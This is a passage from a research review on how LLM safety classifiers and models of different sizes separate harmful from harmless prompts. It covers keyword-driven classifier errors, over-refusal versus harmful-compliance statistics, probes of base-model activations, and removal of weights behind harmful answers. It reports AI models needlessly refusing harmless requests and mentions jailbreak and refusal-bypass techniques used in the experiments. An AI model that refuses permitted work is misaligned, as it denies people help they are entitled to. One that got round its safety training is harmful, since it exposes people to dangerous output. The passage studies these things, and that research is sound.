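Tasawong and colleagues then tested WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, on meaningless strings of words. Both flagged more strings as harmful when the words came from the list tied to harm than when the words were random. In the opposite test, the researchers added words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard accepted 135 of these prompts and WildGuard accepted 20. Based on their ordinary error rates, they would have accepted about 40 and 5, respectively, without the added words. Classifiers of similar size can evidently differ a lot in how much they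 rely on such cues.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the influence of keywords from WildGuard's decisions. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and computed

adjusted score = *f*(prompt) − *α*·*λ*·*f*(shuffled prompt),

where *f* is the classifier's output, *λ* depends on how many keywords the prompt contains and *α* sets the strength of the correction. At full strength, correcting for harm-related keywords raised precision, the share of flagged prompts that were really harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%. But the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The keywords had been helping WildGuard to catch real harm, and removing their influence did not give it a better understanding to use instead.

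Changing the training data is a more direct remedy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, so that the classifier has to learn from the difference in purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had classifiers write out the user's intent before choosing a label. After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifiers often described the intent of a harmless prompt correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of alarming words in their own description.

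## Needless refusals in small and large released models

Developers often release a model in several sizes with broadly similar training, so anyone can compare the sizes without training anything. These comparisons are less controlled than Kim and Kim's, in which every base model received the same safety examples, but they cover many more models and include some below 2 billion parameters. In one of the largest, *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models.

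### What improves with size

Deniz and colleagues group their tests into nine "services", score each from 0 to 100, and average the scores. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, the average rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only about 3 points more by 27 billion. They conclude that models probably need some minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that above about 4 billion parameters the developer's training matters more than size.

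The overall score is weak evidence of whether a model understands harm, because it also covers areas such as factual accuracy, secure code and privacy. Qwen3.5 scored 14 points higher at 4 billion parameters than at 0.8 billion, and about 9 of those points came from factual accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety tuning. The over-refusal score rose by 9.5 points and the safety score fell by 9.6, so together they contributed almost nothing to the gain.

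The table shows the services that matter here. Higher is better in every column, so a high over-refusal score means few needless refusals.

| Model | Over-refusal score | Safety score | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 69.0 | 94.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 72.9 | 96.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.5 | 85.2 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.7 | 86.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.6 | 85.6 | 99.5 |
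| Gemma 3 1B | 84.3 | 93.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.0 | 93.2 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.6 | 92.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 69.7 | 97.7 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.3 | 98.1 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.3 | 97.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.9 | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 58.3 |

The smallest model in each of these families refused harmless prompts most often, except in OpenAI's open models, where the 20-billion-parameter model scored better on over-refusal (74.5) than the 120-billion one (72.4). The differences between families are also large. Gemma 3 1B did better on over-refusal than Qwen3.5 27B, and about as well as Gemma 4 31B.

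Gemma 4 provides the best evidence that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 31-billion-parameter model needlessly refused much less often than the smallest one, resisted jailbreaks better and was about as safe on ordinary harmful prompts. In Llama 3.2, the larger model also needlessly refused less often, but it did worse on both jailbreaks and ordinary harmful prompts, as it would if it simply refused less of everything. The jailbreak scores are hard to interpret for very small models because some of the prompts are in cipher, and a model that can't decode a request can't give a harmful answer to it.

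The fall in Qwen3.5's safety score comes from two of the nine safety tests, both of which use outside moderation tools to detect toxic content. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41 and 29 on these two and at least 98 on the other seven. The 0.8-billion model must have averaged at least 77 on the same two tests to reach 94.8 overall. Since the jailbreak score also jumps by 36 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters and then barely moves, Alibaba may have trained or configured the two smallest models differently. Gemma 3 shows no similar change between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Deniz and colleagues, however, treat the models within each family as sharing the same post-training.

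The plateau at 4 billion parameters is not general either. Gemma 3's overall score rose by 4.3 points from 1 to 4 billion parameters and by 5.1 from 4 to 27 billion, roughly the same gain for each doubling in size.

### Why a low over-refusal rate can mislead

Over-refusal has to be reported together with harmful compliance, because a model that answers everything never refuses needlessly. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, though their full results include a lower rate, 0.04% for Mistral 7B. Mistral would have been the best model in the audit on over-refusal alone, but it gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of the harmful prompts.

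A hypothetical model that refused a random 1% of all prompts would have had lower over-refusal than 13 of the 22 models in the full results, but it would also have answered 99% of harmful prompts.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates into one number for how well a model tells harmful from harmless prompts and another for how readily it refuses. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals as follows:

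*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Here *H* is the share of harmful prompts refused and *F* is the share of harmless prompts refused. The function *z* converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means the model refuses more readily. The invented model has *H* = *F*, so its *d*′ is zero.

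The last two columns below come from applying the formulas to the audit's OR-Bench rates. This calculation counts every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, although some answered the prompt safely.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful answered unsafely | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
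| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, but their over-refusal rates differed 90-fold because one refuses more readily than the other. DeepSeek-R1 7B and Llama 3.3 70B had identical over-refusal rates, but the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers to nearly seven times as many harmful prompts.

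The *d*′ values are rough, especially for models that almost never answered unsafely. OR-Bench has only 655 harmful prompts, so Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe-answer rate of 0.16% reflects a single response. A model could also reach a high *d*′ partly by responding to the prompts' wording.

Measured over-refusal also depends on the test. Al Hasan and Biswas used all of OR-Bench's roughly 80,000 harmless prompts, most of which modern models answer. Deniz and colleagues used 1,319, and Qwen3.5 27B scored only 43 on them, compared with 91 on XSTest. The audit's XSTest percentages are less useful for comparison. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, the true over-refusal rates on XSTest are 1.8 times as high as reported.

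### Pairs of sizes from one family

Two studies suggest that the larger Llama model refuses fewer prompts, both harmless and harmful. In the audit, Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama 3.1 8B and answered more harmful ones, with almost the same *d*′. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, the 70B model scored 94.0 for over-refusal, where a higher score means fewer needless refusals, and 94.1 for safety. The 8B model scored 90.3 for over-refusal and 96.6 for safety.

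These comparisons mix two Llama releases, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both sizes of Llama 3.1 on 200 harmful prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model fully or partly complied with 8% of them and the 70-billion-parameter model with 22.5%. For Qwen3, the figures were 31.5% at 8 billion parameters and 35.5% at 32 billion, a gap small enough to be chance. The study included no harmless prompts because it was about how models phrase refusals, so its figures can't show whether the smaller Llama understood harm better or only refused more readily.

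In other pairs in the audit, the larger model did better on both measures. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models answered 29.7% of harmful prompts unsafely at 7 billion parameters and 15.7% at 32 billion, and over-refusal fell slightly, from 0.26% to 0.13%. Qwen2.5 had little room to improve, because its 7-billion-parameter version answered only one harmful prompt unsafely. The 32-billion and 72-billion versions answered none unsafely. A harder set of harmful prompts might still have shown differences among the three.

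### Whether the two errors trade off

Across the audited models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas call this their most fundamental result and conclude that a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts is essentially useless for predicting how vulnerable it is to harmful ones. But Deniz and colleagues found that models with better over-refusal scores tended to have worse scores for safety (*r* = −0.22) and jailbreak resistance (*r* = −0.39). A negative correlation means a trade-off in both studies, because the first correlated two error rates and the second correlated pairs of scores.

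The near-zero figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a model built for use in India, refused 41% of harmless prompts but still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. Without it, the correlation across the other 21 models in the audit's full results is about −0.38, close to what Deniz and colleagues found for jailbreaks. That figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.70 to 0.06, so the audit neither establishes nor rules out a trade-off.

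Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the responses. The over-refusal rates the judges assigned to the tested models correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. A human check of 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed doesn't settle which was more accurate, because the human labels reportedly matched one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges disagreed in all 50.

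Differences between developers could also hide a trade-off. A developer with better training data can reduce both errors at once, which raises the correlation across developers even if each of them faces a trade-off. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found a pattern like this in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure as similar as possible. The rank correlation between the two error rates was only −0.099 across all the models, but −0.893 within the Claude family and −0.821 within Gemini. They looked within these families after noticing the pattern, and each family had only seven models, so the exact values mean little.

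Larger open models were safer in this test. After allowing for release date and model family, harmful compliance was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of model size. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest over-refusal rate of all the models, at 57%, yet more than 60% of its responses to harmful instructions were unethical. It therefore seems to have refused harmless instructions more often than it handled harmful ones safely. It had one of the better over-refusal scores in Deniz and colleagues' tests, which use ordinary chat prompts, but that score evidently didn't reflect an ability to recognise harm in an unfamiliar task.

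Models of all kinds had more trouble with harmful instructions that seemed plausible, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than with openly destructive ones. This would happen if they relied partly on alarming wording, but knowing that a change to a life-support machine is dangerous also takes more medical knowledge than knowing not to smash an alarm panel.

### Distillation and tuning for each size

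Developers often tune the small and large versions of a model differently. They frequently train small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger model's outputs. A distilled model may copy the larger model's refusals without acquiring whatever concept of harm produced them, or it may lose safe behaviour because the distillation data covered other topics.

A distilled Llama 3.1 8B shows how large the second effect can be. DeepSeek trained it to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, and Deniz and colleagues compared it with Meta's own tuned version. The over-refusal scores were almost the same, 89.2 for the distilled model and 90.3 for Meta's, but the safety scores were 73.4 and 96.6. Measuring only over-refusal would have missed this 23-point gap. Size can't explain the gap, because both versions have the same architecture and number of parameters.

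*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also varied its safety mix by model size, because 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter ones to become comparably safe. That higher proportion may be why the smaller Llama models refuse more readily. It would tend to increase refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike, which would fit the results for Llama in the audit and in Deniz and colleagues' tests.

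Meta's experiments address this problem better than any comparison of finished models. Meta trained models of both sizes on many mixes of safety and helpfulness data and plotted the two error rates for each mix. The larger model balanced the two better, which Meta attributes to a better ability to tell harmful requests from borderline ones. This is evidence that size improves that ability as well as changing how readily a model refuses, but it comes from only two sizes and from internal prompts that nobody outside Meta can check.

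Larger models may also gain more from better safety examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reflect on a request's safety before answering, and over-refusal fell more in the larger models of the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families. The paper attributes this to larger models reasoning better and so making better use of the reflections. This explanation could hold even if the small models understood harm equally well.

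## Whether base models already represent harm

Meta explains its results by saying that a larger model is better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones. This is hard to test by counting refusals, because refusals also depend on how a developer tuned the model. Examining the base model's activations avoids this problem. If they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alike, the model must have learned the distinction in pretraining. However, it is hard to show that a probe is detecting harm rather than vocabulary.

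### The refusal direction in base models

Much of the belief that base models already represent harm goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 tuned models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one they looked for a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

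*r* = (1/*n*)·Σ *x*(harmful instruction *i*) − (1/*m*)·Σ *x*(harmless instruction *j*),

where *x* is the activation vector at one layer and one token, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of instructions, here 128 each. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and harmful instructions averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then *r* would be (4, 0), and only the first number would help to tell them apart. Each layer and token position gives its own *r*, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal.

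In an appendix, they checked whether this direction already meant something before tuning. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to four of the corresponding base models and measured how closely the activations at the last token pointed along the tuned model's refusal direction:

cos(*x*, *r*) = *x·r* / (‖*x*‖·‖*r*‖).

The cosine was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the tuned models. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety tuning repurposes an existing direction rather than creating a new one.

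The choice of instructions weakens this evidence. Arditi and colleagues derived the directions from harmful instructions in AdvBench and similar collections and harmless ones in Alpaca. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.992. A direction that tracked only vocabulary could therefore have produced the same pattern in the base models, and Arditi and colleagues had no text-only baseline to rule this out.

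In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a probe on the base version of Llama 3 8B distinguished 300 AdvBench prompts from 300 Alpaca prompts with about 99.7% accuracy, and probes on two tuned versions did equally well. The paper warns that such a probe may rely on the prompts' source, topic or phrasing. This warning is more plausible because accuracy was just as high in an early layer, where the network has done little to combine the words into a meaning.

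Other later work has refined the finding but hasn't settled what the direction represents. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that base models refuse some harmful instructions, and that a refusal direction from a tuned model also works in its base model. In the OLMo models, by contrast, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that removing the base model's own direction hardly changed its refusals, whereas a working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning. But the OLMo base model rarely refused the 60 AdvBench prompts even with the direction intact, so removing it could not have reduced refusals much, and the result doesn't show that the model lacked a representation of harm.

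### Four base models and prompts with shared words

Tsatsos tested four base models on prompts whose vocabulary reveals less about whether they are harmful. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 32B and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

The probe was a logistic regression trained to predict whether XSTest labels a prompt safe or unsafe. Each of XSTest's 450 prompts was given to a model as plain text, and the probe's input was the model's activations after one layer, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. This average contains between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.

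Tsatsos then had to stop the probe from memorising exceptions such as "kill a Python process". XSTest contains ten types of safe prompt and eight types of unsafe prompt written as contrasts to them. Tsatsos merged these into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its contrast, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training groups, so the test prompts could not influence the choice. The text-only baseline, which counts short character sequences and has an AUC of 0.728, was trained and tested on the same eight splits.

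Finally, Tsatsos trained each probe and the baseline on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from other sources: 1,319 lookalikes from OR-Bench's hard subset, 655 harmful prompts from OR-Bench and 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The OR-Bench AUCs below measure how well each probe separates the harmful prompts from the lookalikes, and the margins are the differences from the baseline's AUC of 0.640. The last three columns give the share of prompts that the probe rated more likely harmful than not.

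| Base model | XSTest AUC (margin) | OR-Bench AUC (margin) | Harmful flagged | Lookalikes flagged | Ordinary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 (0.15) | 0.747 (0.11) | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 (0.18) | 0.669 (0.03) | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 (0.17) | 0.702 (0.06) | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 (0.20) | 0.840 (0.20) | 81% | 29% | 0% |

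On XSTest, the probe beat the baseline in every model and every test group. Base models evidently represent something relevant that a count of words or characters misses, but it need not be a concept of harm. The baseline learned about English only from a few hundred short prompts, while the probe drew on a pretrained model, which has plenty of information about what a Python process is. Information about which objects are alive would be enough to separate many of XSTest's pairs. A stricter baseline would use word vectors from pretraining but ignore how the words fit together.

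The OR-Bench results are less encouraging. Llama's probe barely beat the baseline, and the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap. The probes flagged about a third of the lookalikes but almost none of the ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos compared the harmful prompts with Alpaca instead of the lookalikes, every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.944, so an evaluation with only ordinary prompts as the harmless class would have made all four look excellent.

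Some of the flagged lookalikes are probably mislabelled harmful prompts, but only a large number of such errors could explain flag rates of 29% to 42%. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

An exploratory test supports the same conclusion. Tsatsos passed the harmfulness direction through the part of the model that converts activations into words, to see which words it made more likely. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, these included "anonymous", "sex" and "contraception", topics that come up in unsafe prompts but are not harmful in themselves. In the two smallest models, the results were unreadable word fragments.

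### Whether the larger of the four did better

The 32-billion-parameter model had the highest AUC on both sets. On OR-Bench it scored 0.840, against 0.702 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and this gap is much too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were sampled. The two models come from the same family, so this is the cleanest comparison of size in the experiment.

The rest of the table doesn't show a steady trend with model size. The mathematics model was the smallest of the four but beat both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on OR-Bench, which would be odd if the probes depended mainly on how much a model knows about harm. Qwen2.5 14B also flagged the most lookalikes. All four models have at least 7 billion parameters, so none is a weak base model compared with the 0.8-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models in the behavioural experiments.

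### The same probe after tuning

Tsatsos also applied each base model's probe, without retraining it, to the developer's chat-tuned version of that model. The AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027 on XSTest and rose by 0.011 to 0.053 on OR-Bench. The probes still worked even though tuning had turned the harmfulness direction by 17 to 34 degrees.

This is better evidence of continuity than the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, because XSTest's wording reveals less about the labels. Whatever the probe detects in the base model is still there after tuning, but a probe that detected only the appearance of harm would also keep working after tuning. A stable AUC also doesn't mean that the probe flags the same share of lookalikes. On DeepSeek's distilled versions of the same four base models, the AUC was stable, but the unchanged probes flagged 38% to 68% of the lookalikes, up from 29% to 42%.

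### Probes that learned the dataset

Wang and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. Their probes learned phrasing and failed on unfamiliar prompts. Most of their experiments used tuned models, but three comparisons included the base versions. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca and a collection of harmful prompts called BeaverTailsEval, with AdvBench as the unfamiliar data.

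| Model | Familiar data, base | AdvBench, base | Familiar data, tuned | AdvBench, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% | 33.1% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 46.7% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 45.7% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues describe the tuned models as marginally better on unfamiliar data, but by these figures the base model did better in two of the three pairs. The failure does not come from tuning.

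Two differences in method explain part of the gap between this study and Tsatsos's. The first is the training data. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, so the probe could succeed by learning the typical wording of each collection. Even a probe on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on data like its training data. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, where that strategy works badly. Still, the scores of Tsatsos's probes fell more than the text-only baseline's when tested on OR-Bench, which partly agrees with Wang and colleagues.

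The other difference is the measure. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy on AdvBench is the share of prompts that the probe flags at a fixed threshold. If all the scores shift downwards on new data, accuracy falls even when harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. Tsatsos saw such a shift. A threshold that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful ones, partly because the probes had been fitted to the XSTest prompts and gave them unusually extreme scores.

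A shifted threshold can't explain all of the failures. Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. The probe on the tuned Llama 3.1 8B flagged 42% of AdvBench and 14% of Dolly, so it could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones to some extent. On the 70-billion-parameter version the shares were 17% and 14%, and on Gemma 3 27B they were 22% and 21%. The probes on these two larger models hardly distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Evidently, a probe whose training data rewards surface cues can fail even on a stronger model, and the same could be true of safety tuning.

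When Wang and colleagues instead asked three tuned models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. The test is too easy to support this conclusion, because it used AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, and classifiers that only count words also do well on such datasets. The test also didn't include base models.

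### Harmful and harmless prompts from one collection

Lee and colleagues drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, to avoid differences between collections. They trained probes at four depths in three base models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2) and in a tuned version of each. The base and tuned versions received exactly the same tokens.

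The base models' AUCs ranged from 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.834 to 0.846 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The tuned versions reached 0.946 to 0.976. At every depth, the tuned model beat its base by only 0.026 to 0.043, so most of the ability to separate these prompts came from pretraining.

The margin over the words, at least 0.06, is smaller than on XSTest, mainly because the words were more informative here. Lee and colleagues also labelled a prompt harmful if models had given it responses that annotators or software flagged as unsafe, and harmless if all its responses were safe. The probes may therefore have learned which subjects tend to draw unsafe responses, which is close to harmfulness but not the same. The best result was 0.944 for the smaller OLMo model and 0.943 for the larger, so size made no visible difference, though a factor of two may be too small to matter.

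### From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The best evidence on weak base models comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, in which Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families. They found the usual datasets unsuitable because a classifier using only the words had AUCs of 0.70 to 1.00 across 14 public safety collections.

They therefore built a set of over 500,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They had Claude rewrite each request from 31 public collections as a real person might type it, without naming the crime, and then write a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, a request about which printer produces "passable twenty pound notes at home" was paired with one about "stage money notes". The typical pair differs by seven words. They used software to reject pairs in which the harmful request contained words like "hack"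 or "steal", or the harmless one contained phrases like "without getting caught".

The main probe was more powerful than Tsatsos's. It read every layer and scored every token, and Wu and Wei trained it on between 32 and a million labelled prompts. With the most labels, the error on the seven Qwen2.5 models fell with size roughly as

1 − AUC ≈ 0.054·*N*^(−0.412),

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling in size cuts the error by about a quarter. On this curve the AUC is about 0.93 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.99 at 72 billion. In the other four families, too, larger models had a lower error on this task.

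The number of labels that a probe needed varied far more than the final AUC:

| Qwen2.5 base model | Labels for AUC 0.80 | Labels for AUC 0.90 | Labels for AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 600 | 560,000 | not reached |
| 1.5B | 210 | 7,100 | not reached |
| 3B | 110 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 7B | 96 | 920 | 19,000 |
| 14B | 69 | 460 | 5,500 |
| 32B | 34 | 350 | 2,300 |
| 72B | 32 or fewer | 120 | 790 |

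The 0.5-billion-parameter model's activations contain a good deal of information that separates the pairs, but a probe needs a very large number of examples to find it. This matters because safety datasets are often small. Kim and Kim, for example, used 256 harmful requests. With about that many labels, a probe on the 72-billion-parameter model has an AUC above 0.90, while one on the 0.5-billion-parameter model is still below 0.80. If safety tuning resembles fitting a probe, the same few examples would teach a strong model the right distinction much more accurately than a weak one.

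The resemblance is loose, because tuning changes the activations themselves and ordinary safety data lacks the matched pairs that would rule out the easy cues. The idea fits the experiment on grammar in RoBERTa, in which models with less pretraining needed more counterexamples before they stopped relying on a superficial rule. It fits Kim and Kim's own results less well. After training on full refusals, their 72-billion-parameter model was not clearly more likely to answer lookalikes than the 3-billion one, although the information needed was presumably easier to find in the larger model. Apparently, tuning does not always use a representation of harm, even one that a probe can find with a hundred labels.

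Wu and Wei's pairs may also contain cues. The filters banned "steal" only from harmful requests and "without getting caught" only from harmless ones, so a probe could infer the label wherever either phrase appeared. Even after a correction, "never" occurred on the harmful side alone in 7,377 more pairs than on the harmless side alone, though that is only about 1.4% of the pairs. The twins may also read oddly, since few people ask how to print stage money at home. Language models are trained to predict text, and larger ones do it better, so a probe might partly detect which request is less natural.

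A prompt contains the same words whichever model processes it, so a fixed vocabulary cue alone can't explain why probes improve with model size. Larger models could still make such cues easier to extract, because their activations contain more numbers for the probe to use. If stronger base models had a clearer concept of harm, probes would be expected to improve, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a generally richer representation of the text. Wu and Wei found a similar power law for probes that detect false statements.

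### Evidence from partly trained models

A base model can be weak for reasons other than its size, such as too little pretraining. The amount of pretraining is easy to vary in principle, because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Wu and Wei probed twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, the earliest after 10,000 of about 1.4 million training steps. They report that probe error falls as pretraining continues. In summarizing this result, they do not say whether it holds for harm in particular, and they ran some of their other supplementary tests only on factual truth.

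Pythia, an older family of small models with many public checkpoints, would suit a direct test of when a representation of harm appears during training, but no one seems to have run such a test on it with a text-only baseline. The test would need that baseline at every stage, because even Bai and colleagues' 13-million-parameter model could sort harmful from helpful conversations fairly well, probably by topic.

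*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the content of the pretraining corpus for 1.7-billion-parameter models and measured how well the models' activations separated safe from harmful text.

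## What safety tuning changes inside the model

A base model that represents harm won't necessarily use that representation when it learns to refuse. Its activations could represent "How do I kill a Python process?" as harmless while the word "kill" still triggers a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a tuned model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. Kwon's results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this description.

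Researchers have tried to find out what connects the two by removing parts of tuned models to see which abilities disappear, and by comparing a model's activations before and after tuning.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights a model needs to write harmful answers. Their main experiments used the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

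For each model they collected harmful answers to 412 AdvBench requests from a copy whose refusals they had disabled. They then gave every weight *W* in the model a score,

*s* = *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*, where *L* = −log *p*(answer | request).

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss *L* by roughly −*s*, where *s* is the weight's score, so a strongly negative score means the harmful answers would become less likely without that weight. For example, if *W* is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and setting the weight to zero raises the loss by about 0.1.

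Some of these weights also matter for ordinary text, so Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, this time ignoring the sign, and kept the weights that mattered most for those examples. They removed about 0.0005% of the parameters, or about 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Further tests used HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests, and a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it is. Because tuned models refuse most such requests, the tests used techniques that get past refusals. With one such technique, removing the weights cut Llama's average score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 0.17 to zero. Removing the weights also lowered both models' scores on trivia questions by about 4 percentage points.

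Removing randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, harmful answers also fell roughly in proportion, so the method evidently can't isolate every ability.

Part of the effect came from stronger refusals. When the researchers disabled the refusal mechanism as well, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 0.46. Under the same conditions, they report reductions of over 90% on held-out AdvBench requests, but those requests closely resemble the ones used to choose which weights to remove.

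### One mechanism for different harms

Orgad and colleagues then chose the weights to remove using only one type of harm at a time, and tested the model on the other types. They left out requests that involved both the chosen type and the tested type, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights for any one type substantially reduced harmful answers of every other type. For instance, the weights that a model used to write malware also contributed to hate speech. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped more with each other than with those for trivia questions.

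This counts against the view that a model has only separate associations with "hack", "bomb" and various slurs, because malware and hate speech share little vocabulary. But it concerns how the model writes harmful answers, not how it recognises harmful requests. A model could use the same weights to write every kind of harmful answer and still refuse requests based on alarming words. The AdvBench answers may also share a format and a compliant tone, and some of the shared weights could produce those. Sparing the weights that matter for Alpaca answers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

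The mechanism doesn't cover every kind of harmful output either. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, can make it give harmful replies to unrelated, innocent questions. Orgad and colleagues reduced this spread by removing weights chosen using examples of such advice. Removing weights chosen using AdvBench answers helped only occasionally, and had a smaller effect.

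After the removal, Llama refused 70% of a set of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The Qwen models usually answered, but often apologised first. Xue and colleagues found that ordinary safety tuning spreads refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests. The weights seem to be tied to whole subjects in a similar way, not only to harm.

### Whether the model still recognises harm

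If the models used the same weights to write harmful answers and to recognise harmful requests, removing those weights should have damaged both abilities. Orgad and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were harmful and why. The table gives the results before and after the removal.

| Tuned model | Harmful prompts called harmful | Harmless prompts called harmful | Quality of explanations (1 to 5) |
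|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% / 100% | 2% / 32% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% / 90% | 0% / 8% | 5.0 / 3.9 |

The models could still recognize harmful prompts, though not as well as the paper's phrase "nearly full" performance suggests. Llama wrongly labeled almost a third of harmless prompts as harmful. The researchers also had to get past refusals to measure recognition, because the altered Qwen model otherwise refused 91% of the questions about whether a prompt was harmful.

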